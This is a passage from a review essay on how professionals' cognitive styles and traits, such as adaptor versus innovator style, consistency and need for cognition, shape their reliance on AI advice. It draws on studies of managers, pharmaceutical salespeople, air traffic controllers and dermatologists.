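The result suggests that studies of professionals would have to vary the direction of the AI's advice to detect the effect of personal preferences. A doctor who likes to order tests may accept the advice whenever it recommends more of them and overrule it whenever it recommends fewer. If the AI recommends each equally often, her overall rate of agreement could look average even though her preference strongly affects every decision.

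### Factory closures and printers

None of the studies of maximisers and algorithms so far involved professionals doing their own jobs. *Can professionals "keep the tiller straight" in organizations?* recruited professionals and measured both maximising and decision style, but it involved no AI. The sample was 61 employees of organisations in northern Italy, made up of 32 juniors with two or three years' experience in their role and 29 seniors who had held managerial roles for at least five years.

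The study examined whether people stick to a decision when somebody changes how it is presented. Participants completed two tasks, followed by the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS) and the 13-item Maximization Scale:

- In the reframing task, participants made decisions such as which of four factories to keep open after a funding cut. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, learned that their choice would cost the other employees their jobs, and rated it again. A smaller fall in confidence counted as more resistance.
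- In the alternatives task, they chose equipment for their company from two options, such as printers at €490 and €820. They also made the choice with a third option, such as a more advanced printer at €1,250. Making the same choice both times counted as resistance.

Juniors and seniors did not differ significantly in resistance on either task. In the whole sample, people with a more dependent style, who look to others for advice, resisted reframing less (β = −.29, p = .026). In separate analyses of the two groups, this link was significant among seniors (β = −.39, p = .037). Among juniors, a dependent style instead predicted less resistance to the added options (β = −.38, p = .034), as did high standards (β = −.36, p = .043). Searching did not predict less resistance to them, although the researchers had expected it to.

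#### What counts as resistance

The researchers interpret high standards as a weakness that makes junior staff easier to influence, but a kinder interpretation is possible. In a classic decoy experiment, the added option is worse than one of the originals, so nobody should want it, but it makes that original look better. The €1,250 printer differs from such a decoy because it costs more but also does more, so a buyer might reasonably prefer it. Someone who agrees with "I never settle for second best" and then picks the best printer is behaving consistently.

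The reframing scores are also ambiguous. A manager whose confidence falls when she hears about the job losses may be easily swayed, or she may be giving proper weight to the consequences. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because neither task had a right answer.

The results may also be due to chance. The researchers looked for links between eight style scores and two tasks in the whole sample and in each group, which makes 48 possible links. If style had no effect, about two or three would still reach significance, and the researchers found four. They had predicted that a dependent style would reduce resistance to both reframing and added options in both groups, but each group showed only one of the two effects. They also did not test whether the links differed between juniors and seniors, so the apparent contrast may be due to the small size of the groups.

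#### From printers to AI

The study gives tentative evidence that style scores can predict whether professionals stick with a decision when it is presented differently. This could matter for AI systems, which often present options as well as recommending one. If the purchasing manager's software adds a premium supplier to her shortlist, her high standards might lead her to choose it even if the software does not recommend it.

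But an AI recommendation is also a claim about which option is best, and the person must decide whether to believe it. Nobody in the Italian study received such a claim, so the results do not show how dependent managers or managers with high standards would respond. A dependent manager might accept the claim as she would a colleague's advice, or ask a colleague whether to believe it.

Findings about added options may also not transfer to decisions that involve algorithms. Lorenz (2022), in *Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a decoy could make people more willing to choose a robo-adviser's forecasts over a human's. The decoy had no effect, either at the start or after participants had seen the forecasts go wrong. However, choosing whose forecasts to use is a different decision from whether to accept a supplier or printer that an AI suggests.

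## Pharmaceutical sales staff and an AI system fitted to their style

Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much cognitive style matters in a real job, which studies of imaginary pension funds and cheese websites cannot show. They ran their experiment inside a multinational pharmaceutical firm and measured how its salespeople performed. They fitted the way of working with the AI to each person's cognitive style, then tested whether performance improved. Most studies instead keep the AI the same and examine which people use it more.

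### Adaptors and innovators

The psychologist Michael Kirton published the distinction between adaptors and innovators in 1976. Adaptors like to improve things within the structure they are given, while innovators prefer to change the structure. A person with either style could be the better salesperson. Suppose orders for a medicine are falling in two sales territories. An adaptor might go through the existing visiting plan, find the doctors nobody has seen for months and book them in. An innovator might question the plan itself and propose online briefings for whole hospital departments.

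Kirton's questionnaire places people on a single scale from strongly adaptive to strongly innovative. Krakowski and colleagues sorted the sales staff into two categories, adaptors and innovators. This is practical for a firm that can run only two versions of a system, but people just on either side of the dividing line hardly differ, so the choice of version for them is nearly arbitrary.

*Unkept promises of cognitive styles* reported that personality questionnaires also predict adaptor and innovator scores well. A firm that fits an AI system to this style may therefore be fitting it largely to personality. The system could work just as well, but the firm might not need a separate style questionnaire.

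Adaptors and people who score high on the planning style of the Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI) are both described as liking order and established methods. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* cites the CoSI alongside Kirton's work, but similar descriptions do not show that the two questionnaires identify the same people. Only a strong correlation between the two scores would justify applying a result about adaptors to planners.

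### Three groups and four changes

According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, the experiment compared three groups. One worked as usual, another received a standard version of the AI tool, and the third received the same tool but with working arrangements tailored to each person's style. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* includes the experiment among those that randomly assigned access to AI. Without random assignment, keen or successful salespeople might have volunteered for the new system and made it look better than it was.

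Krakowski and colleagues tailored work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives. The universities' announcements do not describe the AI's recommendations or the arrangements for each style, but Kirton's definitions suggest how a firm might tailor arrangements to each one. The arrangements in this table are invented examples.

| | Possible arrangement for adaptors | Possible arrangement for innovators |
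|---|---|---|
| Work procedures | Review the AI's suggestions at a fixed point each week | Consult the AI whenever it seems useful |
| Decision-making authority | Follow a suggestion unless a manager approves an exception | Overrule any suggestion without asking |
| Training | Learn the approved steps one by one | Experiment with the system and compare notes |
| Incentives | Earn a bonus for completing the visiting plan | Earn a bonus for winning new kinds of customer |

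All four changes in the table concern the job around the AI. They could alter how staff use its predictions and explanations even if everyone sees the same ones.

### Meetings and sales

Compared with the group that worked as usual, which the table sets at 100, salespeople with the tailored arrangements booked 40% more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers and sold 16% more. Those with the standard version booked 20% fewer meetings and sold 20% less.

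| | Meetings | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as usual | 100 | 100 |
| Standard AI | 80 | 80 |
| AI with tailored arrangements | 140 | 116 |

The gap between the two AI groups is larger than the headline figure. The tailored group booked 75% more meetings than the standard group (140 / 80 = 1.75) and sold 45% more (116 / 80 = 1.45). The Stockholm School of Economics gives no margins of error, so these figures are best treated as rough estimates. The direction is clearer, because Krakowski and colleagues report that tailoring significantly improved sales performance and that the standard group did worse than both other groups.

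In the tailored group, meetings rose 40% but sales rose only 16%, so an extra meeting brought in about 40% as much as an ordinary one. The salespeople may have added their least promising customers last. Or sales may lag behind meetings, which would fit the finding that the sales gain grew over time. If so, the 16% average understates the gain the firm could expect later.

The loss in the standard group is more surprising, because access to AI often helps people who work with customers. The editors also describe a randomised experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on a meal delivery platform, in which AI-generated suggestions helped customer service agents respond faster and improved customers' mood. Less experienced agents gained most. An agent can use or ignore a suggested reply within seconds. Krakowski and colleagues studied what they call unstructured tasks, which have no set procedure, and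 a new system may disrupt such work more. The 20% loss is therefore a reason for caution about introducing AI in this way in this kind of job, but a poor guide to the effects of untailored AI elsewhere.

### Style alone and style matched to the job

The difference between the tailored group and the group that worked as usual is the effect of introducing AI together with the tailored arrangements, while the standard group's difference from the same baseline is the effect of introducing AI without them. The difference between the two AI groups is the effect of the tailoring. None of these comparisons is between adaptors and innovators, so they don't show whether style by itself predicts who relies on AI.

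The two questions can have different answers. Suppose adaptors and innovators both open the system ten times a week when the arrangements suit them and five times when they do not. Style then has no main effect. An employer who knew only that a new recruit was an adaptor could not predict how often she would use the AI, but could double her use by choosing arrangements that suit adaptors. In the terms of the earlier studies, this is an interaction between style and working conditions.

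However, the average gains do not show that this happened. If half the staff were adaptors and both groups started from the same number of meetings, a 40% average rise in meetings could mean 40% for each style. It could also mean 80% for adaptors and nothing for innovators, in which case the arrangements for innovators would have been useless.

A more serious difficulty is that no group received arrangements designed for the opposite style. The tailored arrangements might have been better than the standard ones for everybody, perhaps because the training was more thorough or the bonuses more attractive. To rule this out, the firm would have had to give some adaptors the innovators' arrangements and some innovators the adaptors'. The match itself would matter if these staff did worse than their matched colleagues, but if they did just as well, the firm could choose whichever arrangements it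 liked without measuring style.

Such an experiment can be run on a large scale. GlobeNewswire's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) announced a randomised experiment on how the "personalities" of AI agents combine with those of the people they work with. That experiment studied personality rather than cognitive style, so it does not fill the gap in the sales experiment.

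### Hotel staff and imagined assistants

Liu, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Helping hand or hindering hand?*, did include mismatched pairs. In three online experiments, 150, 202 and 314 hospitality employees in China imagined working with a digital assistant that had either an adaptor's or an innovator's style. In the first, they rated both their own style and the assistant's on items adapted from Kirton's questionnaire, then rated their well-being at work on four items, for a total between 4 and 20. Adaptors averaged 15.97 with a matching assistant and 12.21 with a mismatched one, while innovators averaged 16.56 and 11.00. The other two experiments showed the same pattern. Because each group preferred its own kind of assistant, one assistant being better for everyone cannot explain the result. But the result is close to true by definition, because employees who had just said that they preferred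 innovative thinking to established methods then said that they would be happier with an assistant that thinks innovatively. Nobody received advice or completed a task, so the experiments provide evidence only about what employees expect to enjoy, not about reliance or performance.

### Four changes at once

Even if the match between style and arrangements caused the gain in sales, the experiment cannot show which of the four changes was responsible, because the tailored group received all of them together. The special issue's editors summarise other research in which similar changes had effects of their own, without any reference to style:

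- Greiner and colleagues asked people to estimate Airbnb prices. Both performance pay and prizes for outdoing others made them rely more on an algorithm's advice.
- Kesavan and colleagues found that a US chain of car-parts shops made 4.92% more profit on average when people could adjust the forecasts that went into its stock-ordering algorithm.
- Dargnies and colleagues gave managers feedback on how well they had chosen job candidates. Delegation to a hiring algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

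Incentives, authority and feedback can therefore each change how people work with an algorithm. If the sales gain came mostly from incentives, a firm could avoid rewriting its procedures and retraining its staff. It might also be able to skip the style questionnaire if the same incentives worked for both adaptors and innovators.

A full test would try every combination of tailored and standard versions of the four elements, which requires 16 groups. Half the staff would have tailored training, half would have tailored incentives, and so on, so the researchers could estimate the average effect of each element from the whole sample. But the firm would have to run 16 ways of working at once. A smaller test would use five groups, one with everything tailored and four with a single element returned to standard. If sales fell only in the group with standard incentives, incentives would be the one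 element that had to be tailored.

Testing a package also makes sense because its elements may depend on each other. The freedom to overrule an AI is of little use to a salesperson whose bonus depends on following it. Changing one element at a time might therefore produce no gain, or even a loss, even though changing all four together works well. A manager who only wants to repeat the result can copy the whole package, but the bundling is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know why it worked or to adapt it to a hospital, which has no sales bonuses.

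### Conflicting roles and login records

Krakowski and colleagues looked for the reasons behind both results, and their qualitative evidence suggests that the standard version caused role conflicts and ambiguities. A role conflict arises when a job makes incompatible demands. For example, a salesperson's manager might expect her to keep to the quarterly visiting plan while the AI recommends different doctors every Monday. Her role is ambiguous if nobody has told her which has the final say. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* also mentions disruption to people's workflow.

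The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* adds lack of use to these reasons. Lack of use could explain why the standard version brought no benefit, but it does not explain a 20% loss well, because salespeople who ignored the AI should have sold about as much as the group that never received it. Something about introducing the AI must have made their ordinary work worse, and conflicting demands or time lost to a disrupted routine are better explanations. Qualitative evidence can help identify such causes, but it cannot measure how much of the loss each one accounts for.

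To explain the gain, Krakowski and colleagues analysed records of how often people logged in to the AI system. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case use of the AI. Tailoring increased use, and the increase explained part of the improvement in performance. If, for example, tailoring added ten logins a month and each extra login went with 0.5% more sales, logins would account for 5 of the 16 percentage points. The other 11 would have come about in some other way, such as through better training in selling.

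The evidence that the arrangements affected logins is stronger than the evidence that logins affected sales. The researchers assigned people to tailored or standard arrangements, so they can attribute the difference in logins to the arrangements, but they didn't assign how often people logged in. Salespeople already having a good month might have had more reason to open the system, in which case sales would partly explain the logins.

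Logins also don't measure how much staff rely on the system's advice. A salesperson who opens the system every morning and rejects every suggestion would log in more often than one who opens it once a week and follows them all, despite relying on it less. Sales figures better indicate whether the arrangements worked, but they cannot show whether staff with a tailored system became better at telling good suggestions from bad.

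The experiment probably also used an older kind of AI, because the deadline for submissions to the special issue was 22 December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. Salespeople can now do some of the tailoring themselves by telling a conversational assistant to give them a fixed weekly list or to challenge their plans. A firm would still have to set their bonuses and decision-making authority. Studies of AI tools in terms of cognitive style are still rare, according to *Generative AI as a Cognitive Bridging Partner* (2026), which applies Kirton's theory to generative AI.

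Instead of using the questionnaire, the firm could let people choose their own arrangements. If adaptors reliably chose the fixed weekly list and innovators the freer version, the firm would get the same match without classifying anybody. The questionnaire would be worth using if people often chose badly. A firm could also skip both and fit the system to how each person has handled past decisions.

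## Air traffic controllers and advice that matches their own solutions

Air traffic researchers have tailored advice to controllers' past decisions rather than to their questionnaire scores. They record how a controller keeps simulated aircraft apart, then test whether that controller accepts advice more readily when it matches the recorded solutions.

### Three safe turns

In air traffic control, a conflict is a pair of aircraft that will come too close unless somebody acts. For aircraft cruising between airports, too close typically means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller can resolve the conflict by changing the heading, height or speed of either aircraft.

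Suppose aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B west, at the same height and at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Both are 20 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in two and a half minutes. Anna would turn A 25 degrees to the right so that it passes behind B. If the turn takes effect at once, the smallest distance between the aircraft is:

20 × (1 + sin 25° − cos 25°) / √(2 + 2 × sin 25°) = 6.1 miles

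Ben would turn B 25 degrees left to pass behind A, while Carla would turn it 25 degrees right to pass in front. Both turns also leave 6.1 miles between the aircraft. With Carla's turn, the aircraft would reach their closest point after about 3.2 minutes, compared with two minutes for the other solutions, so she would have to watch them for longer.

If an AI recommends Anna's turn, all three controllers get safe advice, but only Anna would have chosen that turn herself. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines strategic conformance as the degree to which a system's solutions and apparent reasoning match those of the person using it. The advice is conformal for Anna but not for Ben. Carla would turn a different aircraft, but B would still pass first, so whether the advice matches her style depends on which feature of the solution matters to her.

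### Replays disguised as automation

The first large test was part of MUFASA, a European project on air traffic automation. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, began by resolving conflicts without advice. Each faced the same four conflicts four times, in traffic that the researchers had rotated and relabelled so that no one would recognise it.

About three weeks later, the same controllers handled the traffic again with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

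| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant, and controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings. The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advice matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests this may be because they had less time to evaluate recommendations when traffic was busy.

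Controllers who accepted advice that matched their own solution might have chosen that solution anyway, so the 75% acceptance rate partly measures agreement rather than reliance. The 56.6% acceptance rate for advice that differed from their own solutions is better evidence of influence. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, and some controllers may have changed their minds since the first session.

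The experiment also cannot show whether controllers rely on advice appropriately, because every recommendation resolved the conflict and the researchers told the controllers that it would. In real use, matching advice could reinforce bad habits. If a controller habitually reacts too late, a system that copies her will recommend acting late, and she will probably agree. Westin warns that people can accept and trust personalised systems regardless of how well those systems perform.

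### The follow-up with 14 controllers

The Shannon controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions when these were presented as advice. To investigate why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, using a right-angle conflict like the one between A and B (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, 2015). They considered three explanations: that controllers resist advice from machines, that the display showed too little information, and that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way.

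A study of five experienced controllers tested the first explanation. The researchers told them in some runs that the advice came from automation and in others that it came from another controller. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so the study could show little about whether the source of the advice, or its match with their own solutions, affected acceptance. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

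Nine trainees used a simpler and a more informative display in a test of the second explanation. They said the informative one made the advice easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of recommendations with both. They accepted 14 of 18 matching recommendations (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%), and the difference was not significant. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports the same experiment, so it does not count as another replication.

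The match was probably also looser than at Shannon. Westin and his colleagues based the matching advice on each controller's typical solution instead of always replaying an exact one. They had recorded those solutions on the simpler display, and trainees tended to make more speed changes with the informative one. A trainee's typical solution on the simpler display may therefore not have been what she would have chosen on the informative one.

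### Consistency with past decisions

The third explanation matters most for measuring style, because a system can copy a controller's way of working only if the controller has one. Westin examined the solutions that the Shannon and Swedish controllers had produced without advice. He counted controllers as consistent if they solved a conflict the same way in at least three of four attempts. "The same way" can mean several things:

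| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that turns | A | B | B |
| Where it passes the other aircraft | Behind | Behind | In front |
| Aircraft that passes first | B | A | B |

Any two of these controllers agree on just one of the three rows. A controller who switched between Anna's and Carla's solutions would be consistent only about which aircraft passes first.

The Shannon results varied just as much with the level of detail. For one conflict, the 63 recorded solutions included 32 different combinations of aircraft, type of change and direction, and only one of the 16 controllers was consistent at that level. For another conflict, all 16 consistently sent the same aircraft first. Personalisation is of little use in either case, because most controllers had no stable solution to copy in the first and all of them wanted the same outcome in the second.

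Of the 14 Swedish controllers, 11 were consistent about whether the aircraft they turned first passed behind or in front, making the same choice in at least three of four attempts. Someone tossing a coin each time would meet this standard 62.5% of the time, so about nine of the 14 would look consistent by chance. All five experienced controllers met it, as did six of the nine trainees. Five people choosing at random would all meet it about one time in ten, so the result only hints that experience makes controllers more consistent.

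Inconsistency could explain the rejections at Shannon, but only if controllers changed their preferences often. Suppose they always accepted the solution they currently preferred and accepted any other 56.6% of the time, the rate at which they accepted colleagues' solutions. To accept 75% of their own earlier solutions, they would need to have changed their preference in about 58% of cases. That is plausible if they care about small details of a solution, but much less so if they care only about which aircraft goes first.

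#### What controllers said they would do

After the simulation, the Swedish controllers also described how they would resolve the same conflict in a still picture. Four said they would take B behind A, and none said they would take A behind B. In the simulation, seven had consistently resolved the conflict so that A passed behind B, and only one had consistently resolved it so that B passed behind A.

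A questionnaire about this conflict would therefore have misrepresented the group. The still picture lacked time pressure and moving traffic, which may explain some of the gap, but a style questionnaire lacks them too. Controllers did have some insight into their own habits, since those who rated themselves as more consistent tended to be more consistent in whether they chose to pass behind or in front (a rank correlation of .49).

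### Personal, group-average and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with models and ran trials in Italy and Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, report 35 operational controllers in one passage and 36 in another. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), who present the detailed results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, count 34 and exclude two with faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

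Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts without advice, made up of six conflicts repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they received advice on two of those conflicts from three sources:

- A personal model recommended what that controller tended to do.
- A group model recommended what the controllers tended to do on average.
- An optimised model ignored their preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

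The researchers combined each source with three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also included a text explanation stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations for both conflicts.

The personal models were simpler than the name suggests. The researchers tried to train a neural network on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they built each model from patterns they found in the controller's six attempts at each conflict. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction and distance across those attempts.

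#### Agreement, understanding, workload and trust

Controllers rated their agreement with each recommendation from 0 to 100. No source of advice came out best everywhere.

| Conflict | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, paths crossing at 68° | Optimised, ahead of personal and group |
| Italy, paths crossing at 134° | No overall difference |
| Sweden, paths crossing at 68° | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
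| Sweden, paths crossing at 134° | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

For the 68° conflict, controllers' actions matched their ratings in Italy but only partly in Sweden. In Italy, they changed the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles after optimised advice, 1.52 miles after group advice and 1.62 miles after personal advice. In Sweden, they changed it by 0.70 miles after personal advice, 1.45 miles after group advice and 2.02 miles after optimised advice, although they had agreed with optimised advice more than with group advice. No two of the Swedish figures differed significantly.

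The Italian result is weaker evidence against matching advice to the person than it appears, because the personal advice may not have matched. Controllers also rated how closely each recommendation resembled what they would have done, and for the 68° conflict in Italy they rated the optimised advice as closer than the personal advice. The trial therefore shows how hard it is to build a good personal model from six attempts, and is less informative about the effect of advice from a model that works.

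Ratings of understanding differed between the nine combinations only in Sweden. Group advice seemed hardest to understand for the 68° conflict and optimised advice for the 134° conflict, although no single comparison was significant. Workload differed only for the 134° conflict in Italy, where it rose as advice became less personal, but no two sources differed significantly. The researchers did not ask controllers to rate their trust. The closest substitute is how often controllers accepted or altered the advice, but this measures reliance rather than trust.

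Transparency had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond slightly less favourably when there was more of it. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personal advice with little transparency is the best combination, because controllers do not need an explanation when the system is doing the right thing. That reasoning assumes the advice is right. If an explanation reveals a weakness in the advice, a controller who then rejects the advice is using the explanation well.

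### The preferred separation margin

The clearest pattern in MAHALO concerned the distance controllers like to leave between aircraft. Some work close to the 5-mile minimum, while others leave a wide margin. The optimised model targeted about 7 or 8 miles in Italy and between 10 and 11 in Sweden, so the same kind of advice could suit one controller and irritate another.

In each trial, the researchers split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual margin was to the optimised model's target. The closer half generally responded more positively. For the 134° conflict in Italy, with the full explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. In Sweden, the corresponding changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

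These groups had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers chose the comparison after noticing that controllers' margins fell into two clusters. With seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of transparency, there were up to 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer half. The exception was in the 68° conflict in Italy, where controllers further from the target agreed with the advice more than closer ones did when they saw only the line.

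The margin may also explain the disappointing effect of transparency. A controller who sees only an arrow may not notice that the system is aiming for 10.5 miles when she would leave seven. Once the text states the figure, she can see the difference and correct it. The explanation has then improved her understanding but reduced her acceptance, which would look like a failure in a study that measured only acceptance.

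### Work from 2025 and 2026

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled whether controllers accept advice more when it matches their own solutions. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers from the previous decade and concludes that controllers tend to. However, the trainee result was non-significant and the MAHALO trials had mixed results, so that conclusion depends heavily on the Shannon experiment and a few smaller studies.

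In one of those studies, Guleria and colleagues offered controllers advice that copied their usual behaviour, advice that minimised travel time, and advice that balanced the two. Controllers liked the copied advice best but liked the balanced advice almost as much, so a system might save time without losing much acceptance. In another study by the same group, a highly consistent controller accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to his or her own, whereas one with less radar experience was more flexible. This compares only two people, so experience is just one of many possible reasons for the difference.

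*Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* (Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for an assistant that adapts to a controller's workload. Unlike style, which should last, workload can change within minutes.

### Recorded behaviour and its cost

A questionnaire gives a person one score for all situations, whereas their recorded solutions can be used to predict how they will respond to a particular piece of advice. Anna and Ben could have the same score on the planning scale of the Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI) and accept the same number of recommendations over a year, but make opposite decisions about nearly every one. The Shannon experiment could detect this kind of difference because it compared how each controller responded to advice that matched their own solutions and advice that didn't.

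Controllers do differ on conventional tests of cognitive style. Westin cites a test of preference for words or shapes, in which 31% of controllers leaned towards words, 22% towards shapes and 47% towards neither. But none of the simulations compared controllers' solutions with scores like these, so nobody knows whether a style questionnaire could predict which aircraft a controller would turn.

Recorded behaviour shows what a person did but not why. Anna may turn A because she likes tidy solutions, because her instructor taught her to, or because her control centre expects it. Only a liking for tidy solutions is a cognitive style in the usual sense. If the reason is her training or her centre's expectations, her recorded solutions may still predict which advice she accepts in that centre, but they may be no guide to how she would use an AI elsewhere.

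The larger obstacle is the amount of data. *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* describes models that learned from individuals' solutions and predicted the type and direction of their commands reasonably well. Westin and colleagues add that the predictions were better for more consistent people. According to the 2025 survey, Guleria and colleagues needed more than 570 conflicts from two controllers, an average of about 285 each, to train two models that predicted only changes of heading. MAHALO collected 36 conflicts per person in a three-hour session. At that rate, collecting 285 from one controller would take about eight sessions, whereas the CoSI questionnaire has only 18 items.

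A system that adjusts only the separation margin would need much less data, since it would estimate one number instead of a controller's whole way of working. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust that number themselves while the system optimises the rest. This would require almost no data, but it would rely on self-report again. Controllers who misdescribed how they would resolve a right-angle conflict might also misjudge their usual margin, so a developer would need to check their settings against the margins they leave in practice.

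## Dermatologists, need for cognition and cognitive reflection

A hospital that cannot record hundreds of decisions by each doctor could instead measure how willing its doctors are to think hard. It could ask how much they enjoy doing so (need for cognition) or give them problems with tempting wrong answers (the Cognitive Reflection Test). Either measure might predict appropriate reliance better than a rational or intuitive style does, because people usually have to stop and think about an AI's answer to notice that it is wrong.

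### Skin lesions and a simulated AI

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this idea on 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. They recruited most of them by emailing the members of a German professional association. The dermatologists rated images of 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After rating each lesion, they saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own.

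The researchers simulated the AI and told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate. They made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions out of the 24. It gave a position on the scale but no explanation.

The AI's advice made little difference to the dermatologists' accuracy. They were right in 63.9% of cases on their own and 64.9% with the AI, although they would have reached 79% by always following it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569).

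On these figures, wrong advice changed 14% of right answers, while right advice corrected 10% of wrong ones. But the scoring rule makes right answers easier to lose than to gain. For a malignant lesion, an answer had to be above 60 to count as right. Suppose one dermatologist starts at 65 and sees wrong advice of 20, and another starts at 35 and sees right advice of 80. Both are 45 points from the advice, but the first loses a right answer by moving five points, while the second has to move 26 to gain one. By weight of advice, which does not have this problem, right advice moved the dermatologists slightly more than wrong advice did (p < .001), though both averages round to 0.1.

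#### Which traits predicted reliance

Küper and colleagues measured five characteristics of the dermatologists: need for cognition, years of experience, propensity to trust technology ("Technology is reliable"), enjoyment of exploring technical systems, and control beliefs (confidence in one's ability to master technology). They also asked the dermatologists how much they trusted this particular AI.

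| | Trust in the AI | Weight of advice | Switching to right advice | Keeping a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | More | More | More | Less |
| Years of experience | Less | Less | Less | More |
| Enjoyment of technical systems | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found |
| Control beliefs | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found |
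| Need for cognition | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found |

Two traits predicted how much dermatologists relied on the advice, but neither made their reliance more appropriate. Dermatologists with a high propensity to trust technology accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and experienced dermatologists accepted less of both kinds. The effects were small. One more point on the five-point propensity scale raised switching to right advice by about 2.5 percentage points, through greater trust, and lowered by about three points the share of right answers they kept.

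Trust explained about 6% of the variation in switching to right advice and about 4% in keeping right answers. The article gives 24% and 21%, but its test statistics show that these are the correlations (.24 and .21), not their squares. The trust questions were about the system the dermatologists had just used, so trust may have led them to follow its advice, but following the advice may also have raised their trust.

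The researchers planned to put all the traits into one statistical model, but it fitted the data badly, so they analysed each trait separately. The results for experience and propensity to trust are therefore not adjusted for each other, although older doctors may differ from younger ones in both.

#### The null result for need for cognition

Need for cognition predicted neither trust (p = .50) nor the weight of advice (p = .60). The study was large enough to detect a correlation of about .19 reliably, so a strong link is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The 95% range for the effect of one point of need for cognition on the weight of advice is about −0.03 to 0.05, so it could be about as large as the estimated effect of one point of trust (0.05).

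The analysis of appropriate reliance is less conclusive, because it tested only whether need for cognition affected reliance through trust. A dermatologist who enjoys hard thinking might respond to a surprising suggestion by examining the lesion again. She would then catch more of the AI's mistakes without trusting it any less, and this analysis would not detect that benefit.

Küper and colleagues suggest that the task gave people with a high need for cognition too little to think about. The dermatologists saw no patient history and no reasons for the AI's answer, so after a second look at the image they could do little except accept or reject the advice. On this view, need for cognition would matter more if the AI's advice came with an explanation.

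#### Experience in other medical studies

The scoping review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 45 studies of clinicians using AI. It found that clinicians' existing views of AI influenced whether they accepted its advice, which agrees with the result for propensity to trust. It found no reliable link between experience and accepting AI advice. Senior clinicians may improve less with AI than junior ones, but studies disagree. The more experienced dermatologists did not improve less, as those with up to five years of experience improved by 0.7 percentage points and the rest by 1.1, a difference that was not significant.

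In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, by contrast, AI support especially helped inexperienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which experience gave some protection against bad advice. When the supposed AI misjudged a mammogram, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

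The radiologists' drop is far larger than anything in the dermatology study. Their system had gained credibility by being right on all of the first ten mammograms, whereas the dermatologists received right and wrong advice in random order and had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A trait that protects people from bad advice makes little difference when hardly anyone follows the advice, so an effect of need for cognition would have been hard to detect in the dermatology study, even if one exists.

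### Need for cognition outside medicine

Before 2025, studies of lay people had given a mixed but fairly hopeful picture. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier works in support of the view that people with a higher need for cognition follow wrong AI advice less often. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, review several such experiments in more detail:

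- In a 2021 study, people with a high need for cognition generally did better at adjusting meals with an AI's help.
- In a 2022 study, they learned more about nutrition when the AI gave explanations without recommendations.
- In a 2023 study of maze solving, need for cognition made no detectable difference to overreliance on a hard task.
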